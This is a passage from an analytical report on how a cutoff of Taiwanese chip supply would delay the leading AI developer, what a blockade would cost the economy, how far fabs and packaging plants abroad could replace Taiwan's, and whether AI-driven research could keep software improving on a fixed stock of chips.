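A complete cutoff would be harsher. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research computing as the last. While the chip stock triples every year, software efficiency triples too. After a cutoff, the remaining chips can run slightly fewer experiments each year, so efficiency rises by roughly the same amount each year instead of tripling. It reaches about twice its starting level after one year, three times after two and just under four times after three. Allowing for failed chips, effective compute peaks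 at about 3.4 times its starting level after six or seven years and then declines. The leader reaches a goal that needs a doubling of effective compute about ten months later than it would have without the cutoff, and it never reaches a goal that needs a tenfold increase.

That version is probably too pessimistic, because it gives no weight to researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add them, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff was growing about 1.6× per year. By their formula, if the staff kept growing at that pace, software would still improve by about 1.3× per year in the long run with no new chips, which is slower than the slow case in the table. But if AI systems could do much of the research, the supply of researchers could grow far faster than any company can hire. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude this possibility, which they call a software-only singularity.

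So in the model, delays are short if software progress can continue on the existing chips and very long if it can't. Two analysts who agree on the number of chips, their failure rate and the leader's goal could still disagree about whether a cutoff would delay the leader by months or by a decade.

### When some chips still arrive

Few cutoffs would stop every chip. Suppose that a fraction f of last year's deliveries (again in H100-equivalents) keeps arriving each year. The stock then changes in the first year by

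f × (1 − 1/G) − 0.09

At G = 3, last year's deliveries make up two-thirds of the stock. If new deliveries continue at a tenth of last year's volume, they add 6.7% to the stock and nearly offset the 9% that fails. If they continue at 30%, they add 20%, and the stock grows by 11% after failures. The stock stays constant if deliveries continue at 13.5%, so the holder would have to stop more than 86% of them to shrink it. At G = 1.5, the holder would only have to stop about 73%, because deliveries are a smaller share of the stock.

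Surviving deliveries also shorten the delay, here for a goal that needs ten times today's effective compute:

| Share of last year's deliveries that continues | Delay if software gains 3× per year | Delay if software gains 1.5× per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 30% | 0.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 0.7 years | 2.7 years |

When software is improving slowly, a leader that keeps even a tenth of its chip deliveries reaches its goal more than a year sooner than it would with none. So a leader that expects fast software progress has less reason to pay for backup factories.

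Bloomberg Economics (2026) calculates that losing Taiwan would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62%. The supply of accelerators would probably fall further, because much of the remaining capacity belongs to other manufacturers and accelerator designs are tied to TSMC's process.

Packaging is a further obstacle. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, Mickle's investigation for the New York Times, reports that Nvidia's first AI chip made in Arizona, celebrated in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC doesn't expect to open its packaging plant in Arizona until 2029, according to *美國AI命脈緊繫台灣 美前眾議員籲「加快軍售」*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 on a Wall Street Journal article by the former congressman Mike Gallagher. Until then, wafers from Arizona count toward f only if someone else outside Taiwan can package them.

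### A rival that keeps building

The leader's position is at risk if a rival keeps adding chips after the leader has stopped. A delay that affected everyone equally would matter less. Since 2022, roughly seven times as much computing power has gone to the United States as to China. If the American stock decayed by 9% per year while China's doubled every year, the two would be equal after about two and a half years. If China's grew by 1.5× per year, they would be equal after about four.

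Whether a rival that catches up in chips also reaches the goal first depends on how fast software improves. Suppose the leader needs ten times its current effective compute, so a rival with a seventh of its chips and equally good software needs about 72 times its own. Suppose also that the rival's stock doubles every year and that both sides' software improves at the same pace. If software improves 3× per year, the leader arrives after 2.3 years and the rival after 2.4, which is too close to call. If software improves 1.5× per year, the rival arrives after 3.9 years and the leader after 7.4. Slow software progress therefore both prolongs the leader's delay and gives the rival time to overtake.

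China may not be able to keep doubling its stock. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China also depends on Taiwan, because most of its best accelerators, whether bought legally or smuggled in, are foreign designs that TSMC makes.

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep a good part of its advantage in a war, because it would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, and it would still have TSMC's fab in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. The post includes the caveat "pretty uncertain about this" and a request for someone to model the question properly.

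An earlier attempt, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, simulated two fictional companies, one American and one Chinese. After an invasion of Taiwan, the American company merges with its competitors, which gives it 2.5 times as much computing power, but its supply of new chips shrinks. In one scenario it keeps a clear lead. In another, where China invades in March 2026 and also steals one of the American company's models, the lead lasts three months. The inputs are guesses, but it is true that a rival can also catch up by stealing a model.

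How much of its lead the leader loses also depends on who cuts off the chips. A Chinese blockade would leave China's own fabs running while the United States lost most of its supply. If Taiwan or South Korea refused to sell to American companies but kept supplying others, those customers would gain on the United States. If the suppliers cut off everyone outside China, the United States would keep its lead over its allies but not necessarily over China.

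### What losing Taiwan's chips would cost the economy

The delay and the loss of position build up over months or years, but the economic damage would begin much sooner, because factories that make phones, cars and computers need a steady supply of chips. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that companies can't easily stockpile or substitute chips as they can oil. Switching suppliers requires software changes and new certifications, which can take a long time.

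The most detailed recent estimates are from Bloomberg Economics, published in February 2026. For the first year, they are:

| Scenario | World GDP | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | −12.5% |
| US–China war | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | −40% |

In the war scenario, the world loses about $10.6 trillion. The US, whose economy is roughly $32 trillion, loses about $2.1 trillion in that scenario and about $1 trillion in a blockade.

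To get these figures, Bloomberg Economics first estimates how many chips the world would lose, then assumes that output in industries that use chips falls by about as much as their chip supply. In a blockade, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%, and production in industries that use older chips, such as carmaking, falls by 30%. The analysts then add the effects on suppliers (a carmaker that cuts production buys less metal, for instance) and shocks to trade and financial markets. Industries that use chips directly produce about 5.3% of the world's output, worth almost $6 trillion.

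Assuming that output falls in line with chip supply could overstate or understate the loss. Stockpiles would reduce it, while production of anything that needed one irreplaceable Taiwanese chip could stop completely. If every industry that uses chips shut down in a war, the world's loss would exceed 15%. Bloomberg Economics also assumes that the blockade lasts a full year, though it expects a real one to end much sooner.

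Other estimates vary widely. Mickle reports that a confidential 2022 study by the consulting firm McKinsey for the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a halt in Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%. Outsiders can't check the study's assumptions. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics & Peace, estimates that a blockade would cut world output by 2.8% in the first year, about half Bloomberg Economics' figure. An older and deliberately rough estimate by Rhodium Group, a research firm, is that companies using Taiwanese chips could lose as much as $1.6 trillion in annual revenue. This isn't comparable with a loss of GDP, because revenue counts the same goods several times as they pass between companies.

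Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, but the McKinsey study found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months.

The blockade estimate is a better guide to the leverage of a cutoff than the war estimate, because much of the war's cost comes from fighting, broken shipping routes and the end of trade between the United States and China. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of South Korea's loss to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. That would make chips about two-thirds of the damage, but South Korea is unusually dependent on electronics, so the split for the United States could be quite different.

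Even the blockade figure covers more than a cutoff of accelerators, because most of the industries in the calculation make phones, computers, vehicles and machinery. If a holder withheld only accelerators, or the memory they need, most of those industries would keep running, and the immediate loss would be much smaller than 3.2%.

On the other hand, Bloomberg Economics warns that its estimates for the US may understate the damage from a slump in AI investment. Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centers at about 3% of US GDP. If that spending stopped, GDP would fall by less than 3% because much of the money pays for imports, but construction workers, equipment makers and shareholders would still lose. Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026) cites a BCA Research forecast that US share prices would fall by 40% in a full military conflict and 10% in a blockade.

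Epoch AI notes that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. In the delay model, they progress more slowly but don't stop, provided that software keeps improving. Gallagher therefore seems to go too far in imagining that a blockade followed by an invasion would halt frontier AI development altogether.

### Does the loss shrink as the stock grows?

Economic estimates so far don't show the leader becoming safer each year as its data centers fill with chips. An earlier Bloomberg Economics study, as Invezz reports it, put the American loss at 6.7% in a war and 3.3% in a blockade, almost the same as the 2026 figures, although the computing power sold worldwide grew about twelvefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. This is weak evidence that the stock doesn't help, because the Bloomberg calculation depends on the flow of new chips into factories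 and doesn't include installed accelerators.

Financial exposure has increased. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, which reported the earlier study, put the combined market value of TSMC's 20 largest customers at around $7.4 trillion. In the 2026 study, the ten largest alone are worth $14 trillion. The estimated global loss from a war has fallen slightly. Bloomberg put it at more than 8% in June 2026, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026).

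Demand for computing power has also kept pace with supply. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive said that chips, not electricity, were the bottleneck, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that the company kept building what it thought was an aggressive amount of infrastructure and then finding uses for more. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock of chips took a year to triple. Epoch AI doubts that Anthropic's revenue can keep growing this fast, and one company's revenue is a poor measure of an economy's dependence.

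The delay model can show when growing dependence outweighs a growing stock. The total loss is the length of the delay multiplied by the loss per year of delay. As the leader approaches a fixed goal, K falls toward 1 and the delay shrinks steadily to zero, but the loss per year rises as companies and governments find more uses for AI. Let h be the natural logarithm of the factor by which the loss per year grows annually. The total loss is greatest if supply stops 1/h years before the leader would have reached its goal with normal supply.

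If the harm from a year's delay triples annually, a leader loses most from a chip cutoff that comes about 11 months before it would reach its goal. If the harm doubles annually, the worst time is about 17 months before. The leader becomes more vulnerable until that point and less vulnerable every month after it.

Suppose that the leader needs 100 times its current effective compute, that G and A are both 3, and that the loss from a year's delay triples annually. With normal supply, the leader would reach its goal in just over two years. Compared with the loss from a year's delay now, the loss would be about 2.5 times as large if the cutoff came today and 4 times as large if it came 14 months from now. For later cutoffs the loss falls quickly, reaching zero about 11 months after that. If the leader needs only ten times its current effective compute, the loss hardly rises before it starts to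 fall.

Leverage from delay therefore declines steadily when the leader has a fixed goal, is close to it and can keep improving its software on the chips it has. Slower growth of the stock reduces the loss further. Leverage rises before it falls when the goal is far off and dependence on AI is growing fast. If the leader's goal is to stay ahead of a rival that keeps building, the goal advances as the leader does. K then doesn't fall, the delay doesn't shrink, and the loss grows for as long as dependence does.

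The economic damage, by contrast, shrinks only as the industries that need new chips find them outside Taiwan or learn to manage with fewer, because a carmaker can't use a data center's accelerators in its cars. A leader could reach its AI goal and no longer fear delay, while a blockade of Taiwan could still cost it about $1 trillion in the first year.

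## How soon could fabs in the United States, Japan and Germany replace Taiwan's?

The leader can limit the harm from losing Taiwan's chip supply by getting chips elsewhere. TSMC is building nearly 20 plants, five or six of them outside Taiwan. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, also have advanced fabs running or on the way. The table shows the situation in early December 2026. Its last column covers only printing an accelerator's processor, not packaging it.

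| Site | Process | Wafers per month | Start of production | Could it print accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 4nm | 20,000 (planned) | Late 2024 | Yes, and it already does |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 3nm | 30,000 (planned) | Third quarter of 2027 | Yes |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | 2nm | Not announced | 2028 at the earliest | Yes |
| TSMC Arizona, later fabs | Mostly 2nm or newer | Not announced | No dates | Yes |
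| TSMC Texas (proposed) | 2nm or newer | Not announced | 2031 | Yes |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, fab 1 | 22–28nm | 45,000 | Late 2024 | No |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 2 | 3nm | 6,000 at first | December 2028 | Yes |
| TSMC joint venture, Dresden | 12–28nm | 40,000 (planned) | Late 2027 at the earliest | Only very old designs |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2nm and older | Not published | Running | Yes |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2nm | Not published | 2026–27 (planned) | Yes |
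| Intel Arizona | 18A, roughly 2nm class | About 40,000 when full (reported) | Late 2025 | In principle |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2nm | 6,000 at first, 25,000 later (planned) | Fiscal 2027 (planned) | In principle |
| Terafab, Texas | Undecided | Unknown | No firm date | Depends on the process |

The Arizona wafer figures come from plans TSMC announced in 2020 and 2022, so current output could be somewhat higher or lower. The 2020 plan was for 20,000 wafers a month at the 4nm fab. The 2022 plan was for 600,000 a year, or 50,000 a month, at the first two fabs together, which leaves 30,000 a month for the 3nm fab.

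### Sorting out the dates

Reports conflict on which process TSMC's second Arizona fab will use. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), an account of the company's October earnings call, gives it as 2nm, but TSMC's own statements point to 3nm. SemiWiki (2026) quotes chairman C.C. Wei saying in April that the fab would use 3nm. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he listed three new 3nm fabs, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. UDN's *台積電亞利桑那廠12/4辦擴建典禮 2奈米考慮落腳德州* still gave 3nm in November. The confusion may come from the third Arizona fab, which TSMC plans to run at 2nm.

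According to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*, Wei said on the October call that the 3nm fab's building was finished and workers were installing machines. He said production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan.

The 2nm fab is harder to date. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that machines will start moving in during September 2027. At the 3nm fab, she puts that step in the fourth quarter of 2026, about three quarters before production. The same gap would put the first 2nm output in mid-2028, which fits the estimate of 2028 at the earliest in 周 (2026), *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology lists the fab only as due to operate by the end of the decade, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Arizona Buildout Projected to Support More Than 21,000 Jobs* (2026). The schedule may have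 slipped, since Focus Taiwan reported in January that the machines would arrive before the end of 2026.

A Texas campus is further off and might not be built. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* describes TSMC's application for a cut in school taxes. In it, TSMC plans to start building in 2027, begin operating in 2031 and reach full operation in 2032, but the application doesn't commit the company to buying the land. By 2031, A14, the process after 2nm, should have been in volume production for about three years, so the Texas fab would open at least a generation behind.

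Elon Musk's Terafab, a fab that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build one county away, has the least certain schedule. Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was discussing using Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the fab. Musk had suggested only that TSMC might sublease part of it.

In Japan, TSMC had planned to make 48,000 wafers a month at its second Kumamoto fab, on processes from 6nm to 12nm. It expected more demand from AI, so it switched to a plan for far fewer wafers, made on a 3nm process. Japan's industry ministry has approved a first phase of 6,000 wafers a month from December 2028. UDN's *熊本二廠 台積3奈米製程獲准* reports that the final capacity depends on how much subsidy the government provides.

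The Dresden fab won't help with accelerators. TSMC owns 70% of it, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own the rest. TSMC intends it for car and industrial chips. The partners originally aimed to start production by the end of 2027, but The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that Wei said in January the date would depend on demand. Nvidia's V100 accelerator of 2017 used a 12nm process, so Dresden could in principle make a similar chip, but with a small fraction of an H100's performance.

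Samsung, Intel and Rapidus could all become alternatives to TSMC, but only for chips designed for their manufacturing processes. Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make Tesla's next AI chips in Taylor, Texas. Intel began volume production on 18A in Arizona in late 2025, mostly for its own processors. Rapidus has never run a fab at volume. After a cutoff, Nvidia would need a year or more to adapt its current designs for any of the three, unless it had done the work beforehand. Nvidia has switched before, using Samsung for its 2020 gaming chips and returning to TSMC for the next generation.

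### Why TSMC is building in America

TSMC's first Arizona plan, in 2020, was worth $12 billion. The total has since grown to $265 billion, including $100 billion added in July 2026. World Journal's *川普將首訪台積電鳳凰城廠 黃仁勳是否同台受矚目*, citing Arizona's commerce authority, lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center in the plan. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants*, citing a Digitimes report based on unnamed sources, describes a larger plan with 12 fabs and four packaging plants, which TSMC has not confirmed.

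Washington has used both money and threats to bring chip production to the United States. The Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and offered up to $5 billion in loans. Boursorama's *Trump va donner le coup d'envoi des travaux d'extension de TSMC* reports that Trump has accused Taiwan of stealing the American chip business and pressed it to reduce the concentration of factories on the island. In a January 2026 trade deal, the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan offered another $250 billion in credit guarantees. Trump credits his tariffs for TSMC's expansion.

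Wei says his biggest customers asked for it. This is also plausible, since American customers provide about 77% of TSMC's revenue. The company expects overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points in the next few years, and later by three to four.

The schedule is not firm under either explanation. When an analyst asked in July how quickly the extra $100 billion would turn into capacity, Wei said it would depend on the market. If spending on AI fell, TSMC could slow the later fabs, and Taiwan would keep its share of production longer than the announcements imply. A 35 percent federal tax credit requires construction to begin before the end of 2026, which gives the company a reason to break ground now and decide later how fast to build. TSMC scheduled the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of the Arizona site for December 4, 2026, with Trump attending.

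### From wafers to accelerators

Nvidia's B200 is a convenient test case for estimating how many accelerators these fabs could make, because Arizona's 4nm fab can print its processor chips. Each B200 contains two of these chips, of roughly 800 square millimeters apiece, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece.

A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for 88 such chips if they covered it perfectly. Rectangular chips don't fit a round wafer well, and a standard correction for the edge leaves about 64:

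70,700 / 800 − (π × 300) / √(2 × 800) ≈ 64

Neither company publishes the yield, so suppose that 70% of the chips are usable, including those that Nvidia sells with faulty sections switched off. That gives 45 good chips per wafer, enough for about 22 B200 accelerators. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so one wafer provides about 50 H100-equivalents. At a 50% yield it would provide 37, and at 90%, 66.

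At 20,000 wafers a month, the 4nm fab could therefore print about 5 million accelerators a year, or 12 million H100-equivalents, if it made nothing else. The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. One fab of moderate size could have printed nearly all the accelerator processors the world bought that year, because accelerators, though expensive, use few wafers.

In practice, the fab also makes other chips. WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom* lists Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm as customers alongside Nvidia. In a cutoff, the American government could presumably give AI chips priority over phone chips, which would hurt Apple and Qualcomm.

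Demand is harder to project. On the trend described earlier, yearly additions grow 2.5× and reach about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A slower path comes from TSMC's January 2026 forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow at a yearly rate in the mid-to-high 50s of percent from 2024 to 2029 (call transcript, MarketBeat, 2026). By July, growth was above that forecast, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The slow column below assumes 57% yearly growth from 2025 to 2030.

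The supply column counts TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan as if they all made only accelerators. For 2028 it includes the 4nm and 3nm fabs in Arizona at their planned capacity. For 2030 it adds Kumamoto's 6,000 wafers and, optimistically, two 2nm fabs in Arizona at 20,000 wafers a month each, which Tom's Hardware uses as the size of a typical module.

| Year | Possible output outside Taiwan | Demand, slow path | Share covered | Demand, 2.5× trend | Share covered |
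|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 million | 20 million | 60% | 33 million | 36% |
| 2028 | 30 million | 50 million | 60% | about 200 million | 15% |
| 2030 | 58 million | 124 million | 47% | about 1,300 million | 4% |

All figures are in H100-equivalents. If other customers kept half of the wafers, it would be reasonable to halve the supply column. The fast column understates what the overseas fabs could contribute. Meeting the 2030 figure would take about 26 million B200 wafers, more than TSMC makes of all kinds in a year, so the trend can continue only if each wafer delivers far more computing power than it does today. In that case, 3nm and 2nm wafers from Arizona would deliver more too. The slow column is a fairer comparison. In it, the overseas share doesn't rise between 2026 and 2030, because demand grows about as fast as TSMC's overseas capacity, which is expanding quickly.

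Still, even a third of demand is a lot, because a leader whose stock had been tripling needs only about 13.5% of its last year's deliveries to keep the stock from shrinking (see the previous section). Counting only wafers, Arizona may already make enough.

### The packaging gap

Making wafers outside Taiwan is not enough, because the processors still go to Taiwan for packaging. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) reports that Wei said in October that TSMC still couldn't meet demand for CoWoS, its advanced packaging method, despite large yearly expansions.

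TSMC has planned packaging plants in Arizona for some time, but in January 2026 it was still applying for a permit for the first one. As the previous section noted, it doesn't expect to open packaging there until 2029. UDN's *台積電美國新廠4日擴建典禮倒數 業界四大預測一次看* (2026), a preview of the December ceremony, lists the timetable for local CoWoS among the details the industry was still waiting to hear. Amkor, an American packaging firm that signed an agreement with TSMC in 2024, may start sooner. It broke ground in Arizona in October 2025 and aimed to begin production in early 2028.

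A new packaging plant may also not have enough capacity. The usual industry estimate is that a carrier wafer (the silicon on which TSMC assembles the parts) has room for about 16 B200s. At that rate, packaging everything that the 4nm fab could print would take about 27,000 carrier wafers a month. Newer accelerators need bigger carriers, so fewer fit on each wafer. 周 reports that TSMC now mass-produces carriers 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine exposes at once, with yields above 98%, and plans carriers 14 times that area for 2028. A plant sized for today's chips would package far fewer accelerators of that size.

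Intel sells a rival packaging method, EMIB, and does some packaging in New Mexico. This might be the quickest way for a prepared leader to replace Taiwan's packaging, but accelerator designers would have to adapt their products first.

The most important date for the leader is probably 2028 or 2029, when packaging opens in Arizona, rather than 2027, when the 3nm fab opens. If a blockade began in early 2028, Arizona could be making enough processors for tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year, with nowhere to package most of them.

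### What else stays in Taiwan

Even with local packaging, a fab abroad would still depend on Taiwan for other things, including staff. In 2024 about half of TSMC's roughly 2,200 Arizona employees had come from Taiwan. The company now employs 3,500 people there, presumably with a growing share of local hires, but a fab depends on a small number of engineers who know how to fix a process when yields drop. If Taiwan called its engineers home, the machines would keep running for a while, but the fab would get worse at recovering from problems. It's hard to say how much worse, or how much money would persuade the engineers to stay.

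Some of TSMC's suppliers have followed it to Phoenix, but a fab there still depends on Taiwanese firms for parts, chemicals and maintenance. The Texas application includes a shop for making the masks that each new chip design needs, which suggests that TSMC wants its American fabs to be more self-sufficient. The whole industry, wherever its fabs are, relies on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and mostly Korean memory.

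Of the ways overseas fabs depend on Taiwan, research would take the longest to matter and may be the hardest to replace. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan and then copies them abroad. Wei said in July that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. An Arizona fab that lost contact with Taiwan would keep making 3nm or 2nm chips, but it wouldn't get A14. The planned research center in Arizona might eventually change this, though TSMC has consistently described Taiwan as its main base. When it first planned six Arizona fabs, TSMC said they would hold about 30% of its capacity at 2nm and below.

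Taiwan's government also wants to keep the newest processes at home. In November 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC could use abroad only processes at least two generations behind its best. How strict the rule is depends on which generations officials count. The full generations are 3nm, 2nm (in production in Taiwan since late 2025) and A14 (due in 2028). If only processes in volume production count, 3nm will be one generation behind when the second Arizona fab opens in 2027, and the rule would forbid using it there. If A14 counts while TSMC is still developing it, 3nm is already two generations behind and the rule would allow the fab, but a 2nm fab in 2028 would still seem too early. TSMC's plans for Arizona suggest either a looser count or exemptions, and Taiwan can tighten either one in a future negotiation.

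How much this lag matters depends on the kind of cutoff. If the fabs in Taiwan were destroyed, nobody would get A14 chips, and an Arizona fab one generation behind would be among the best in the world. If Taiwan instead refused to sell to the leader but kept supplying its rivals, the lag would put the leader behind them.

### On whose soil?

Fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto both reduce Taiwan's share of production, but they affect leverage differently. The leader can protect a fab on its own soil, subsidize it, order it to put accelerators ahead of phones and, in an emergency, take it over. Taiwan or South Korea would still have some influence through the engineers and the owner's headquarters, but neither could halt production overnight, and nobody could blockade the wafers. Wei insists that TSMC must run any fab at Terafab, which would protect the company's know-how but wouldn't give Taiwan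 control over a building in Texas.

A fab in Japan moves some of Taiwan's leverage over the AI leader to Japan. The leader is less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan, but it has to stay on good terms with the Japanese government, which could refuse export licenses. A middle power that subsidizes a 3nm fab therefore gains a small part of the leverage Taiwan has now.

At 6,000 wafers a month, Kumamoto could print about 3.6 million H100-equivalents a year, or only 3% of the slow path's demand in 2030. Japan's share would be about 15% if Rapidus reached 25,000 wafers a month and its chips were as good as TSMC's, which is a big assumption because Rapidus hasn't yet made chips in volume. The Dresden fab would give Germany no leverage over the supply of accelerators, but it would make European carmakers less dependent on Taiwan. That would reduce their losses in a blockade and give Germany some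 influence over other buyers of older chips.

South Korea is in a stronger position. Samsung's fabs there could replace TSMC's for chips designed for Samsung's process, and the country's memory makers already have leverage over the supply of every accelerator, wherever its processor is made.

### One supplier or several

In the first section's example, a single supplier could win a $300 billion concession because a 25% chance of a $2 trillion loss is an expected loss of $500 billion. If four states split that supplier's production equally, each acting alone could impose a loss of about $500 billion. At the same 25% chance, the expected loss would be $125 billion, so the leader would refuse a $300 billion demand from any of them. If the other three had enough idle capacity to replace a third of the missing chips, the expected loss from each threat would fall to about $83 billion.

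If the four made the same demand together, the combined threat would be worth $500 billion again. Fabs run close to full capacity when demand is high, so for the first year or so each refusal would hurt even if another supplier kept selling. Later, though, if three suppliers were refusing, the fourth could sell at very high prices and would have a strong incentive to expand. Wei told analysts in October that he had no intention of leaving any business for TSMC's competitors, which suggests how companies would respond to that incentive. Once any one supplier could fill the whole gap, the threat would work only if all four held out. If each had a 70% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all four would is only 24%.

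The leader may also be one of the suppliers. If current plans hold, most advanced capacity outside Taiwan and South Korea will probably be in the United States by 2030, and no coalition of the other suppliers could take that capacity away.

Four states that each make processors can replace one another, but they can't replace a state that packages the processors. A state that controls all of either stage can stop the supply of finished accelerators on its own. Building fabs in more countries while leaving the packaging in Taiwan therefore weakens the threat any state can make by withholding processors, but leaves Taiwan's power to stop supply almost unchanged, at least until the Arizona packaging plants are working at scale.

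## Could AI progress without new chips, or rebuild the industry faster?

AI might shorten the delay that a chip cutoff causes, in two ways. If AI systems can do AI research, the leader could keep improving its AI on the chips it already has. Advanced AI might also speed up the construction of new fabs and their supply chains, which would shorten the cutoff.

### How fast software improves

Software efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so it triples when a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates of the yearly gain. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his coauthors estimated about 3× in 2024. Hans Gundlach and his coauthors later estimated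 1.5× for small models and 2.5× for frontier ones. Estimates that also cover the later stages of training are higher, including Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 3.5×, which has a very wide interval, and the 10× that Ho published in February 2026.

Data over a longer period show a similar rate for pretraining. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5× per year.

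All of these estimates come from years in which developers also had far more chips each year, so none of them shows how fast software would improve on a fixed stock. Gundlach's finding that gains are larger at the frontier suggests that some new methods only pay off in bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms help only while A is below T, so if T stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too. Pooling the leader's chips for one training run would raise T, but only once.

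### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

The optimistic argument relies on a feedback loop. AI systems do research that makes AI software more efficient, the same chips can then run more and better AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software again. If each round brings a bigger gain than the last, progress accelerates without new hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this possibility and the main objection to it. A leader cut off from new chips would only need software to keep improving at about the present rate, which is much less than an explosion.

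The objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. As the easy ideas run out, each further improvement takes more experiments, so past some point extra AI researchers would just wait for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If research labor substitutes well for computing power, a lab with few chips can compensate by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully. If the two are complements, the scarcer one holds back the whole process. Forethought uses a standard formula for this:

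pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is research labor, both set to 1 today, and ρ measures how well one substitutes for the other. When ρ is negative and K stays fixed, the pace of progress can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, even with unlimited research labor.

| ρ | Fastest possible pace on a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× today's |
| −0.4 | 6× |
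| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.15 | about 100× |
| 0 | No limit |

Epoch AI argued against a software explosion by citing an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. It concluded that an explosion with the same ρ would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought replies that manufacturing is a poor guide because the estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labor by thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Forethought adds that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments isn't really fixed.

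A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and better software doesn't let developers run more of those. Forethought responds that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress didn't slow. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim, but it is weaker evidence that progress would continue after a cutoff, because the total supply of chips still grew in every year of that decade.

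Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would let progress speed up a great deal before the chip shortage mattered. It puts the chance of a software explosion, which it defines as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware, at 10–40%. It calls the research a rough note and the numbers very tentative.

Even the pessimistic 6× ceiling on the pace of research would help a leader that has lost its chip supply. In the harshest version of the delay model, a leader without new chips never reaches a tenfold goal. If AI researchers raised the pace of research to 6× on the day of the cutoff, the leader would reach that goal in about 1.8 years. So the holder's threat could be weak even if the bottleneck argument is right about an explosion.

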